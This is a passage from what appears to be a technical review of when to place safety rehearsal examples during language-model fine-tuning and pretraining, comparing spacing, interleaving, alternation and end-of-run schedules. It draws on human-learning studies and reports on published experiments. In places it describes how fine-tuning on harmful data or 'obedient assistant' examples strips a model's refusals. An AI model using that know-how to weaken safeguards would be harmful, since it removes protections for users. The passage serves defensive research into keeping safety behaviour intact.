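An older approach searches for a good schedule instead of choosing a pattern in advance. Klasson, Kjellström and Zhang (2022) did this for image recognition tasks in *Learn the Time to Learn*. They assumed that a developer can store all the old data but has time to replay only a little of it. For each new task, the developer decides how to divide a small, fixed number of replay examples among the old tasks.

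A simple experiment showed that the timing of replay matters. A network learned to recognize handwritten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1. The experimenters saved ten examples of those first two digits and replayed them during only one of the four later tasks. Average accuracy on all five tasks was highest when they replayed the examples during the last task. The amount of rehearsal was nearly the same in each condition, and rehearsal shortly before the test worked best. The experiment had only one rehearsal period and no training after the test, so it doesn't show how to space several rehearsals or how long the benefit lasts.

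For longer schedules, Klasson and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of choices and concentrates on the promising ones. In each trial, they trained the network on the entire series of tasks. The table gives average accuracy on three image datasets, with ten replay examples per task.

| Schedule | Digits | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random division among old tasks | 94.9% | 95.9% | 91.8% |
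| Equal division | 94.0% | 95.8% | 91.0% |
| Best schedule from the search | 97.9% | 98.3% | 94.6% |

The search improved accuracy by 2.5 to 3.9 points over equal division, but equal division was a weak baseline. It did slightly worse than random division on all three sets. In some of the schedules the search found, the intervals between replays of the same task grew longer, although the overall pattern was irregular.

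This search is impractical for an ordinary training run because it needs many complete runs to find a schedule for one. Klasson and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate program that chooses replay examples based on the network's current accuracy on each task. On a new set of letters, average accuracy was 92.6% with this program and 91.5% with equal division. On new pictures of clothing, it was 92.1% with the program, 92.8% with equal division, and 94.1% with a simple rule that replayed any task whose accuracy had dropped too far below its best. A schedule learned on one kind of material may therefore not suit another, so schedules from classification or summarization may not carry over to refusals. Klasson and colleagues did not test safety behavior either.

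### Early and late losses

The main argument for widening the gaps between replays is that forgetting is fastest at the start. Feng and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss on earlier tasks while their model learned new ones. The loss rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps, but by 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. Nearly 70% of the total increase came in the first 120 steps. Smaller weight updates can't explain much of the slowdown up to about step 170, because the day-7 replay came at roughly the point that constant updates would predict.

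Early rehearsal might also help with the stability gap, a sudden drop in performance on old tasks just after training switches to a new one, often followed by a partial recovery. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars named it in 2023. Such a drop would favor early rehearsal on optimization grounds alone, without relying on research on human memory. But if performance recovers anyway, preventing the drop may make little difference to the finished model. A developer who tests the model only at the end would not see the drop.

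The evidence on whether refusals follow this pattern is mixed. In Fang and colleagues' run without safety examples, the model lost most of its safety early. But Wang and colleagues' Qwen model lost most of its safety late, and Guo and colleagues' LoRA-trained Llama model was still safe after 100 examples but not after 5,000.

Widening gaps may be the wrong choice if safety declines slowly at first. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the number of virtual days since the last rehearsal, as it can near a minimum of the safety loss, and that each rehearsal repairs it completely. If the damage after one day is 1 unit, rehearsing on days 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 lets it reach 64 units during the final eight-day gap. Five rehearsals at equal three-day gaps protect the model much better, keeping damage to at most 9 units, even though the first rehearsal comes two days later. Real rehearsal is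 unlikely to repair everything, however, and the squared relationship holds only for fairly small changes.

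## Interleaved and blocked practice

Spacing concerns the time between two rehearsals of the same material, and interleaving concerns what fills that time. A student with three types of problem can block them (AAABBBCCC) or interleave them (ABCABCABC). Interleaving always adds some spacing, because other problems separate those of the same type. But a student can space blocks without interleaving them, by doing one block of type A on Monday and another on Thursday. In the running example, the even blocks space the safety examples without mixing them into the task data, while shuffling both spaces and mixes them. Chen (2021) argues that the two effects have different causes. If so, evidence for spacing doesn't automatically support interleaving.

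### Painters and mathematics problems

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, found that students learned to recognize painters' styles better when the painters were interleaved than when they were blocked. They had expected the opposite, because seeing one painter's works in a row should make their common style easier to notice. They showed 120 students six landscapes by each of 12 painters, with each painting shown for three seconds. Half of the painters appeared in blocks and half were interleaved. The students then had to name the painters of new landscapes. In the first round of the test, they were right 61% of the time for interleaved painters and 35% of the time for blocked ones. When separate groups of students saw only one kind of order, the scores were 59% for interleaving and 36% for blocking.

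In another experiment, students only had to say whether a new painting was by any of the painters they had studied. Interleaving raised correct recognition from 67% to 77%. False recognition was similar for both orders, so the students had become better at telling painters apart, not just more willing to say yes.

The students misjudged what had helped them. In the first experiment, 78% did better with interleaved painters, but 78% rated blocking as at least equally effective. Blocked practice feels easier, and results during practice can also favor it. Taylor and Rohrer (2010), in *The Effect of Interleaving Practice*, had children practice four kinds of math problem in blocked or interleaved order, with the same spacing in both. Those who interleaved did worse during practice but scored twice as high a day later as those who blocked. The errors suggested that interleaving had mainly helped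 them choose the right procedure for each problem. A developer who compared schedules by the loss on safety examples during training could likewise pick the wrong one.

Rohrer and colleagues then tested interleaving in schools. In a 2014 classroom experiment summarized in The Learning Scientists' *Interleaving* (2021), students scored 72% on the kinds of problem they had interleaved and 38% on those they had blocked. *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, from the US Institute of Education Sciences, which funded the research, describes a larger trial with 787 students in 54 Florida classes. Both groups worked through the same problems over about four months, but in a different order. On an unannounced test a month after a review, the interleaved classes scored 61% and the others 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. This is close to a matched-dose comparison, although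 interleaving also spread each kind of problem over more time.

The benefit may be much smaller elsewhere. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results from a repeat of the trial in eight US school districts. Among 813 students, the advantage of interleaving was only 0.18 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance. The new trial used an online platform and lasted a full year instead of half a year, and these differences may explain part of the drop.

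### When blocking works better

*Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) combined 238 results from 59 papers, with 8,466 participants. On average, interleaving was better than blocking by 0.42 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.67 for paintings, 0.35 for photographs and 0.34 for mathematics, but there was no reliable effect for explanatory texts or tastes. For words, blocking was better by 0.39. One correction for unpublished results lowered the overall average to 0.29, though separate checks found signs of missing studies only for artificial pictures.

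The usual explanation is that people compare neighboring examples. A viewer notices what distinguishes a Seurat from the Braque before it, but notices shared features when one Seurat follows another. Interleaving should therefore help most when different categories look alike and the members of each category look different, and Brunmair and Richter found this pattern across their studies. Blocking should work better when the categories are easy to tell apart and the common feature is hard to find. Kornell and Bjork created such a case with word puzzles, in which people had to find the one word that completed six phrases (*fire* for "___ truck", "___ wood" and so on). People later recalled 34% of the answers when the phrases for each puzzle came together and 22% when they were mixed with other puzzles.

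Researchers have tested the role of contrast by separating consecutive examples while keeping the spacing between examples of the same category fixed. In one experiment with photographs of eight bird species, some people answered a trivia question before every photograph, while others answered eight questions in a row and then saw eight photographs in a row. Both groups had the same average number of questions and photographs between two pictures of the same species, but people whose photographs were separated by questions identified fewer new birds. Similarly, Brunmair and Richter found that interleaving had an advantage of 0.73 standard deviations when examples followed one another immediately, but no reliable advantage when time passed between them.

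The effect of interleaving also depends on what is interleaved. Brunmair and Richter describe an experiment in which children practicing fractions did better when the types of task were interleaved than when the types of diagram were. For safety examples, mixing refusals with tax questions, mixing several kinds of harm, and mixing harmful requests with harmless look-alikes are three different treatments, and an experiment on one provides little evidence about the others.

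### People and networks can need opposite orders

Shuffling is the most fine-grained form of interleaving, because a single batch can contain both a tax question and a harmful request. Neural networks usually need some mixing of this kind, though people sometimes do better without it.

*Comparing Continual Task Learning in Minds and Machines* (Flesch et al., 2018) compared people and neural networks on the same problem, which was to decide from pictures which trees would grow well in each of two gardens. The number of leaves mattered in one garden and the number of branches in the other. On a final test that mixed the gardens, people who had practiced one garden at a time did better than people who had switched between them throughout. The networks, by contrast, learned both rules from mixed training but largely forgot the first rule when trained on one garden and then the other.

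Blocking probably helped people work out one rule without confusing it with the other, and learning the second rule did not erase the first. A network trained in long blocks isn't protected from that kind of forgetting, so the benefits of blocking for people can't justify long stretches of task training without rehearsal. Interleaving may also help people and networks for different reasons, since networks need mixing even when the contrast between neighboring examples teaches nothing.

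### Alternating between safety data and user data

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety method that deliberately uses blocks. It is designed for companies that fine-tune models on data that customers upload, some of which may be harmful. The method takes K₁ steps on safety data, then K₂ steps on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle until the run ends. Huang and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama-2-7B, which they had given safety training themselves. The customer's data consisted of 5,000 examples, usually film reviews to label as positive or negative, with a tenth replaced by harmful requests and harmful answers.

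Alternation alone worked poorly when most of each cycle went to the customer's data. During a long stretch of task steps, the weights moved toward values that suited only the task, and the next safety steps had to pull them back. Huang and colleagues called this movement between switches drift, and suspected that too much of it caused the loss of safety. Their remedy, Lisa, adds a penalty to the loss in each stretch. For the steps on user data, the training program minimizes

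h(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w̃‖²

Here h is the loss on the customer's data, w is the current weights, w̃ is the weights at the end of the preceding safety steps, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The steps on safety data use the same formula, with the safety loss in place of h and the weights at the end of the preceding user steps in place of w̃. The penalty pulls each weight back in proportion to the distance it has moved. If the task loss had a constant slope of 2 for one weight, that weight would stop after moving 2 units with ρ = 1, and after 0.2 units with ρ = 10.

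The table gives harmful compliance for different divisions of a 1,000-step cycle.

| Safety steps / user steps | 900/100 | 700/300 | 500/500 | 300/700 | 100/900 | 0/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation alone | 37.3% | 42.2% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| With the penalty (ρ = 1) | 35.3% | 37.1% | 37.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% | 32.0% |

In the first row, the dose changes along with the schedule, so the effect cannot be attributed to timing alone. With batches of five, a 900/100 cycle contains 4,500 safety examples and a 100/900 cycle only 500. The experiment did not compare, for example, 100/900 with 10/90, which would have kept the dose the same and shortened the stretches between rehearsals.

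The penalty made a larger difference than alternation. With the penalty and no safety steps (last column), the model had the lowest harmful compliance in the table, but its task accuracy fell to 86.0%, compared with about 95% for the divisions that included both kinds of data. Feng and colleagues' replay method for ordinary tasks also benefited more from a penalty on weight changes than from its pattern of gaps. In Lisa, the safety steps seem to matter partly because they let the model change enough to learn the task without losing more of its refusals.

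Huang and colleagues also tested the usual method of mixing safety examples into the user data, which allows a rough comparison of interleaving with blocks. The first column of results shows averages over five shares of harmful data, from none to 30%. The second shows averages over three models trained on school mathematics, with 10% of the data harmful.

| Method | Film reviews, harmful compliance | Mathematics, harmful compliance | Film reviews with no harmful data |
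|---|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 48.3% | 51.0% | 34.6% |
| Mixed | 43.3% | 48.1% | 33.8% |
| Alternating, no penalty | 46.1% | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| Alternating with penalty (Lisa) | 39.6% | 36.2% | 34.9% |

Mixing was better than plain alternation for film reviews and slightly worse for mathematics. Even if the doses matched, the time since the last rehearsal would confound this comparison. Every alternating cycle ends with user data, so the alternating model is tested for safety after hundreds of steps without rehearsal, compared with almost none for the mixed model.

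The last column matters most for developers with harmless data. None of the methods made a real difference there, because training on film reviews alone had hardly damaged the model. The model also wasn't very safe to begin with, since harmful compliance was still 34.0% after training on safety data alone. The Lisa results are therefore evidence about resisting harmful data, but they don't show that alternation protects refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also measured only harmful compliance and task accuracy, so they could have missed a rise in over-refusal.

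### Rehearsal during a task or after it

In *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked when a model should rehearse old tasks together with a new one (concurrent rehearsal) and when it should finish the new task before revisiting the old ones one at a time (sequential rehearsal). In the running example, the "shuffled" schedule is concurrent and the "last" schedule is sequential.

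They answered the question exactly for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Each task has its own true weights, w₁ for the old task and w₂ for the new one, and forgetting is the increase in the squared distance between the model's weights and w₁. For two tasks, concurrent rehearsal causes more forgetting than sequential rehearsal if and only if

(ξ₁ · ‖w₁ − w₂‖² + ξ₂ · σ²) / ‖w₁‖² > 1

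σ is the amount of noise in the data, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are positive constants that depend on the size of the model and the number of new and rehearsed examples. Concurrent rehearsal is better when the tasks are similar and the data is clean. As the tasks grow further apart, sequential rehearsal overtakes it. A condition of the same form, with different constants, holds for the average error on both tasks.

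An example with two weights shows why. Suppose a model with weights (1, 0) has learned an old example with input (1, 0) and target output 1. A new example has the similar input (1, 0.1) but a target output of 0. To fit both at once, the model has to change its weights to (1, −10), and the large second weight will distort its outputs for many other inputs. In sequential rehearsal, the model learns the new example alone and then revisits the old one. If it makes the smallest change that fits each time, it ends at about (1, −0.1). The weights stay small, but the output for the new example is back at 0.99, so the model has lost almost everything it learned from the new example.

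The theory assumes that the model has more weights than examples, that it trains until it fits each set perfectly, and that it has never trained on the rehearsed examples before. Rehearsal of safety examples in a language model usually meets only the first condition. It is also unclear how dissimilar refusals and tax questions are in the theory's sense. In the linear model, dissimilar tasks need different answers to the same inputs. A harmful request and a tax question are different inputs, and a safety-trained model can handle both, so the two tasks may conflict much less than their subject matter suggests.

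Deng and colleagues tested a hybrid of interleaved and blocked practice on image recognition, using one type of network. Before each new task, they compared its gradient with that of every earlier task. They mixed all but the least similar earlier task into the new data, then revisited that one. Over sequences of five tasks, this raised final accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2 points compared with mixing in every earlier task. When they made one task less similar by corrupting its images, the gain was 1.4 to 2.4 points. On the hardest of those image sets, forgetting fell from 15.2 points to 1.9. With 20 tasks, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 4.3 points.

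However, the network was given the task that each test image came from, while a chat model gets no signal that the next request belongs to the safety test. The hybrid also puts some old examples closer to the final test, which would help on its own. Deng and colleagues did not test fully sequential rehearsal on these networks, and neither the theory nor the experiments covered refusals. The case for finishing a run with safety examples depends on direct tests, which are discussed in the next section.

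### Recovery in a fixed cycle

When a model trains on blocks in the same repeating order, it can start to recover what it forgot about a block before seeing that block again, which does not happen when the order is shuffled. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on 100 news articles. The model took ten steps on each article in turn and went through the series five times in the same order. As expected, its loss on the first article rose while it trained on the others. But in the second pass the loss peaked around the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass.

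Yang and colleagues called this anticipatory recovery. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the articles in each pass, and it was stronger in larger models. Taking more training steps on each article generally strengthened it, while altering the text slightly each time weakened it. The model never saw two articles together, so it could not have learned their order from the text. Early evidence suggested that articles close together in the cycle come to have similar representations, so training on one also helps with its neighbors.

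This could mislead a developer who tests a model just before each safety block, assuming safety is lowest then. In a fixed cycle, the low point may come earlier. The effect is unlikely in the running example, which has only one epoch and never repeats a safety example, but it could occur with several epochs if the data stays in the same order. Yang and colleagues measured the loss on articles the model was trained on, so it is unknown whether refusals of new harmful requests would recover in the same way.

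The fixed order also gave a lower loss on each article just before the model trained on it. After the first pass, this loss averaged 1.03, compared with 1.51 for shuffled orders. This helps a system that always receives items in the same order, but users send harmful requests in no fixed order, so a chat model would gain little from it.

### Replay can help the new task

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that mixing in old data can make a model better at the new task. Developers usually expect rehearsal to hurt learning of the new task, and Feng and colleagues' results gave some support to this view, because their model learned new tasks best when they left replay until the end.

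In one study, researchers trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on a small amount of data for one domain, with or without replay, which meant mixing web text into the fine-tuning data. The total number of training steps was the same in both cases. With the best share of web text, the models performed as well as if they had been given 1.87 times as much domain data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the new domain during pretraining, and it no longer helped when three quarters of the domain data had appeared in pretraining.

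The benefit also appeared in larger models. Mixing general instruction data into the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its accuracy at operating websites by up to 4.5 points, from 32.9%. Replaying general text while a similar model learned Basque raised its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2 points. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and because a model that trains repeatedly on a small dataset tends to overfit to it.

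Safety examples probably wouldn't give the same benefit, because they cover a narrow range of requests and often have very similar answers, while the replayed data in these experiments was broad. The experiments also varied the amount of replay rather than its timing. Still, the results weaken the argument that a developer should keep old data out of task training to protect the new skill. The main drawback of including safety examples in fine-tuning may be the extra computing time. Adding 500 of them to 5,000 task examples lengthens the run by 10% under any schedule.

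### Harmful requests beside harmless look-alikes

The contrast account applies most obviously to over-refusal. Interleaving helps people most when categories resemble each other but their members vary. Harmful and harmless requests can fit this pattern: a request to kill a computer process looks much like a request to kill a person, while two harmful requests, such as one for malware and one for a poison, may have little in common. By this reasoning, a model should see each harmful request next to a harmless look-alike. Mixing refusals with unrelated harmless requests, such as tax questions, gives a much easier contrast, from which the model could learn to refuse anything that sounds alarming.

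Random shuffling almost never puts such a pair in the same batch. If the 500 safety examples in the running example consisted of 250 matched pairs, about two runs in three would have no pair sharing a batch. A developer would have to put them together deliberately. No published experiment appears to have tested whether doing so reduces over-refusal compared with shuffling the same pairs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado varied the ratio of harmful to harmless requests, which changes the content of the safety data, not its placement.

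There is reason to doubt that the human effect would carry over. A person who sees two paintings in a row can compare them and decide what to look for in the next one, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only combines the gradients of separate examples. A small calculation shows how little the exact placement might matter. Let a model refuse a harmful request with probability s(a + b) and its harmless look-alike with probability s(a), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The weight a responds to alarming wording and b to actual harm. Both start at zero, so the model refuses half of each kind. A harmful example with a refusal raises both weights by 0.2 times the probability of complying. A harmless example with a helpful answer lowers a by 0.2 times the probability of refusing. After ten examples of each kind, the results are:

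| Order of the 20 examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair in the same batch | 66% | 46% |
| Each pair in consecutive batches | 66% | 46% |
| All harmful, then all harmless | 57% | 40% |
| All harmless, then all harmful | 74% | 53% |

Putting both kinds of example in the same batch made no visible difference compared with alternating between them. Long blocks of one kind did have an effect, but mostly they made the model more or less likely to refuse any request. The gap between the two refusal rates stayed between 17 and 21 points. The first result resembles one from research on people, in which Brunmair and Richter found no reliable difference between showing contrasting examples side by side and showing them one after another.

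A real model has billions of weights, and its internal features change during training, so pairing could have effects that this calculation leaves out. The two placements could also produce different updates under an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW. Opposing gradients for the shared wording cancel before the optimizer computes its update if the pair shares a batch, but if the pair is split, both gradients enter the optimizer's running average of squared gradients and make later steps on the affected weights smaller. It is hard to predict whether this would help or hurt.

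## Safety examples at the end of a run

In the running example, the "last" schedule puts all 500 safety examples in the final 50 steps. Whether this protects refusals better than other schedules depends partly on what happens to the model after the run.

### The retention interval of a frozen model

A model's weights change only during training, so its retention interval is better counted in training steps than in days. If a developer freezes the weights after fine-tuning and deploys the model for two years, the interval is zero steps. The model's refusals don't weaken during that time, though users may discover new ways around them.

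The interval is long if someone trains the model further. A customer might fine-tune it on company records, or the developer might add another training stage to make it more helpful. Each additional step of task training can weaken refusals, and the new data may contain no safety examples.

The formula that Cepeda and colleagues fitted to people's recall scores predicts the best immediate recall when there is no gap between study sessions, while longer gaps work better for later tests. If models behaved similarly, massed rehearsal at the end would suit a frozen model, and spaced rehearsal would suit a model that others will train. Suppose a model with an end block carries out 3% of harmful requests when training stops, and this rate rises by 4 points with every 100 further task steps. With spaced rehearsal, the rate starts at 6% but rises by only 2 points per 100 steps. The model with the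 end block then carries out fewer harmful requests for the first 150 steps and more after that.

### The argument for an end block

For a frozen model, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users receive the weights as they stand after the last training step.
2. Task steps tend to weaken refusals, so task steps that follow a rehearsal undo some of its effect.
3. No task steps follow a rehearsal at the very end of a run.
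4. A block at the end can repair most of the damage that earlier task steps did.
5. Therefore, a given dose of safety examples protects refusals best at the end.

Task steps weaken refusals on average, though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models sometimes became safer while learning to write code. The premise about repair is less certain. Under the "last" schedule, the model starts the final block with the damage accumulated over 500 task steps.

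Recency also gives the end block little advantage over most other schedules. In the running example, the even and widening schedules also finish with ten safety steps, so no task steps follow their last rehearsal. In about six out of seven shuffled runs, at least one of the last two batches contains a safety example. Only the "first" schedule leaves a long stretch of task training after the last rehearsal. To beat the other schedules, the end block has to be better at repairing damage.

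The falling learning rate makes that difficult. The 50 steps of the end block are equivalent to only 2.3 steps at the full rate, or about a third of a step if the rate follows a cosine curve. A developer can avoid this by finishing the task run and then training on the safety examples in a separate stage with a new learning rate. Most of the evidence that late training can restore refusals comes from such separate repair stages, so it doesn't show that a block inside the original run would work as well.

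### Safety before or after helpfulness

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) directly compared training orders after pretraining in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. One set of pairs taught a Llama-3 model to be helpful and another taught it to be harmless. They trained on the two sets in both orders and tested the model after the second stage, with no further training. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answers, with the starting model at 50%.

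| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |

Putting harmlessness last raised the share of harmless responses by 18.5 points and lowered the helpfulness win rate by 9.9 points, so the average of the two scores differed by only about four points between the orders. In both orders, the second stage influenced the finished model more than the first.

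The second stage did not completely override the first. A model trained for harmlessness and then helpfulness was still 18 points safer than one trained only for helpfulness. When helpfulness training came first, 75.1% of the model's responses were harmless, compared with 90.4% after harmlessness training alone.

Huang, Lin and colleagues also tried both orders with their own training data, in which many prompts combined a harmful request with an ordinary one. They describe the averages, about 86% with harmlessness first and 82% with harmlessness last, as comparable. Order had almost no effect on safety, with a harmless rate above 99% both times, but the helpfulness win rate was 8.9 points lower with harmlessness last. If the safety data is good enough, its position may not matter for harmful compliance but may still matter for helpfulness.

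This comparison supports late safety training for a frozen model, but at a much larger scale than the running example. Each stage used about 10,000 pairs for three epochs, and training on preference pairs affects a model differently from training on ordinary safety examples. Training for general helpfulness may also conflict with refusal more directly than training on tax questions does.

### Order in late pretraining

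Late placement can also help when more training follows. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, after 49 billion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining. They trained copies of it on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, varying which came first. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. Every copy then received the same instruction training, which included refusals, and the same DPO training for general helpfulness. The table shows how far refusal of harmful requests fell during the DPO stage, in percentage points.

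| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, harmful requests | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Both orders used the same text in the same amounts, so this is a matched-dose comparison. The figures are averages over three runs. On AdvBench and XSTest, the models trained on safety text first lost about as much refusal as models whose final 500 million tokens came entirely from the web (11.7 and 51.9 points).

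"Last" here means last in pretraining. After the safety text, the model was trained on 100,000 instruction examples and 60,000 preference pairs before it was tested, so the result applies to a long retention interval. It suggests that ending with safety data can be useful even if others will train the model further.

A test before the DPO stage would have missed the benefit of ending pretraining on safety text. In the main experiment, one model finished pretraining on safety text and another on web text. After instruction training, they differed by only about a point in refusal, general ability and instruction following. DPO then lowered refusal by 24.0 points in the safety-text model and 32.2 in the web-text model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to arithmetic problems also did less damage to the safety-text model, which lost 6.1 points, while the other lost 16.9.

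However, the protection shrank as the amount of pretraining grew. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, by 3.0 points after 504 billion, and by about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point reduction varied so much between runs that the true effect could easily be zero. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. Much of what remained was therefore a general tendency to refuse.

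Another pretraining experiment seems to favor introducing safety data earlier. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the run or after 60%, and used only text rated as safe before that point. The safety data included refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers. With ordinary sampling, the models that began receiving this data at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction training. After a further epoch on harmless mathematics problems, starting at 20% worked best. Including the data from the start was best only with a search method that rejected continuations likely to be harmful.

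These results don't conflict with those of Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, because safety data continued to the end of pretraining in all three conditions and was therefore equally recent. The experiment varied when safety training began, which also changed the dose. A model that started 60% of the way through saw safety data for only the last 40% of the run. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter independently of dose because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. That could also happen, however, if an intermediate dose works best. Fang and colleagues found that a 30% share of safety examples worked worse than 10% on the same schedule.

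### Safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers can also add safety data in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction training. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built about 200 million tokens of data from harmful and ordinary prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote out the user's goal, the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences before answering. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 general examples with no safety data. After this fine-tuning, the harmful compliance rate of Qwen3-4B was 7.6%, compared with 13.6% for a version without mid-training. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 11.2% and 26.3%.

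Fine-tuning did little damage to the mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model, whose rate had been 6.6% beforehand. But the general examples used the same reasoning format as the mid-training data, so they may have prompted reasoning about consequences, which a customer's data usually wouldn't do.

Zhao and colleagues also trained on one set of reasoning examples in two ways. Harmful compliance was 22.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.5% after mid-training. No other training followed in either case, so the difference must come from how the model trained on the examples, not from timing. Mid-training, for instance, included the prompts as well as the answers in the loss.

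Pretraining results are only a rough guide to fine-tuning. At 200 tokens each, the 500 safety examples in the running example contain about 100,000 tokens, one five-thousandth of the safety text that Lu, Tang and Cavallaro used. But the examples train refusal directly, whereas the pretraining text mainly changed how well later refusal training survived. The pretraining results are a good reason to test late placement in models that customers will fine-tune, but they don't show how large the benefit would be.

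### Savings and spontaneous recovery

An end block can work only if a model regains its refusals from relatively few examples. People often relearn forgotten material with less effort than it first took, and Ebbinghaus measured this reduction in effort as savings. Savings show that some of the material remained in memory, even if the person could not recall it.

Forgotten responses can also return without relearning, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. Pavlov observed that a dog that had stopped salivating at a signal, because it no longer brought food, partly resumed after a rest. When people learn two word lists in a row, their memory for the first can likewise recover somewhat over a day or two. A frozen model cannot recover this way because its weights do not change over time.

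A model in training sometimes regains an old skill without rehearsing it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3 model on eight tasks in succession. Its accuracy on some earlier tasks collapsed, occasionally to zero, then rebounded during later tasks. This resembles spontaneous recovery only superficially, because further training caused the rebound.

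Savings is easier to apply to models. An experimenter could count the safety training steps that a fine-tuned model needs to reach a harmful compliance rate of 5%, and compare that with the number needed by a model that never had safety training. If the fine-tuned model needs 10 steps and the other needs 40, savings is (40 − 10) / 40, or 75%. Without the second model, fast recovery might only mean that refusing is easy to learn.

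Pham and colleagues' results come close to such a comparison. After mixed training with 100 safety examples, the safety-trained Llama-3 was much less harmful than the pretrained version. But the safety examples were in the data throughout, so the safety-trained model may never have lost its refusals.

### Displaced or erased

Fine-tuning might erase the internal features that a model uses to recognize and refuse harmful requests, or it might leave them largely intact but stop them from controlling the response. A short block of safety examples at the end of the run is much more likely to work in the second case.

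Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to act as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its safety score on harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it for ten epochs on ten harmful requests with refusals that the original model had written, and the score recovered to about 99%. They call this kind of loss spurious forgetting, because the model seems to have kept its knowledge and lost only the ability to apply it to the task.

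Their experiment with invented biographies provides stronger evidence for this idea. They pretrained a new model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model had lost the facts, they retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken after those 150 steps, and to 96% for copies taken after all the training on new people. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have retained those facts.

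Replay in the same experiment gives some support to late rehearsal. When Zheng and colleagues mixed a fifth of the old data into the new task, the model still lost its old behavior at first, but continued rehearsal helped it regain much of what it had lost. It finished with 76.9% accuracy on the old questions, compared with 11.2% without replay. However, refusals may not behave like factual answers.

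*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's loss on 330 harmful test items before and after fine-tuning. Across three models and two training methods, the correlations between the losses before and after ranged from 0.85 to 0.995. For code, medical questions and other ordinary data, they ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to a less influential part of the model without erasing it.

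The correlations are weak evidence for this conclusion. If the losses on three harmful texts fell from 8, 9 and 10 to 4, 5 and 6, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model had become much more likely to produce all three. The same thing may have happened to a smaller degree in the Llama-3.1 model. LoRA fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%, yet the correlation was 0.995.

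Their repair method provides better evidence. It changes the weights in the direction

Δθ = H⁻¹ · ∇L_harm

L_harm is the loss on harmful content, which the method is designed to increase, and H is mainly the curvature of the loss on ordinary task data. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the largest changes where they affect the task least. If the task loss has a curvature of 200 for one weight and 20 for another, equal gradients move the second weight ten times as far. The repair reduced harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1 and from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5. The loss on the task data rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.3 for Llama-3.1 and to 1.4 for Qwen2.5. These results show that a targeted change can restore most refusals of plain harmful requests without undoing the fine-tuning, although this method is not rehearsal.

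### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired fine-tuned models by training each one for ten epochs, a dose of ten, on a single safety example. The example was a question about bypassing system security checks, followed by a brief refusal. The table shows harmful compliance for models fine-tuned either to write database queries or to summarize chats.

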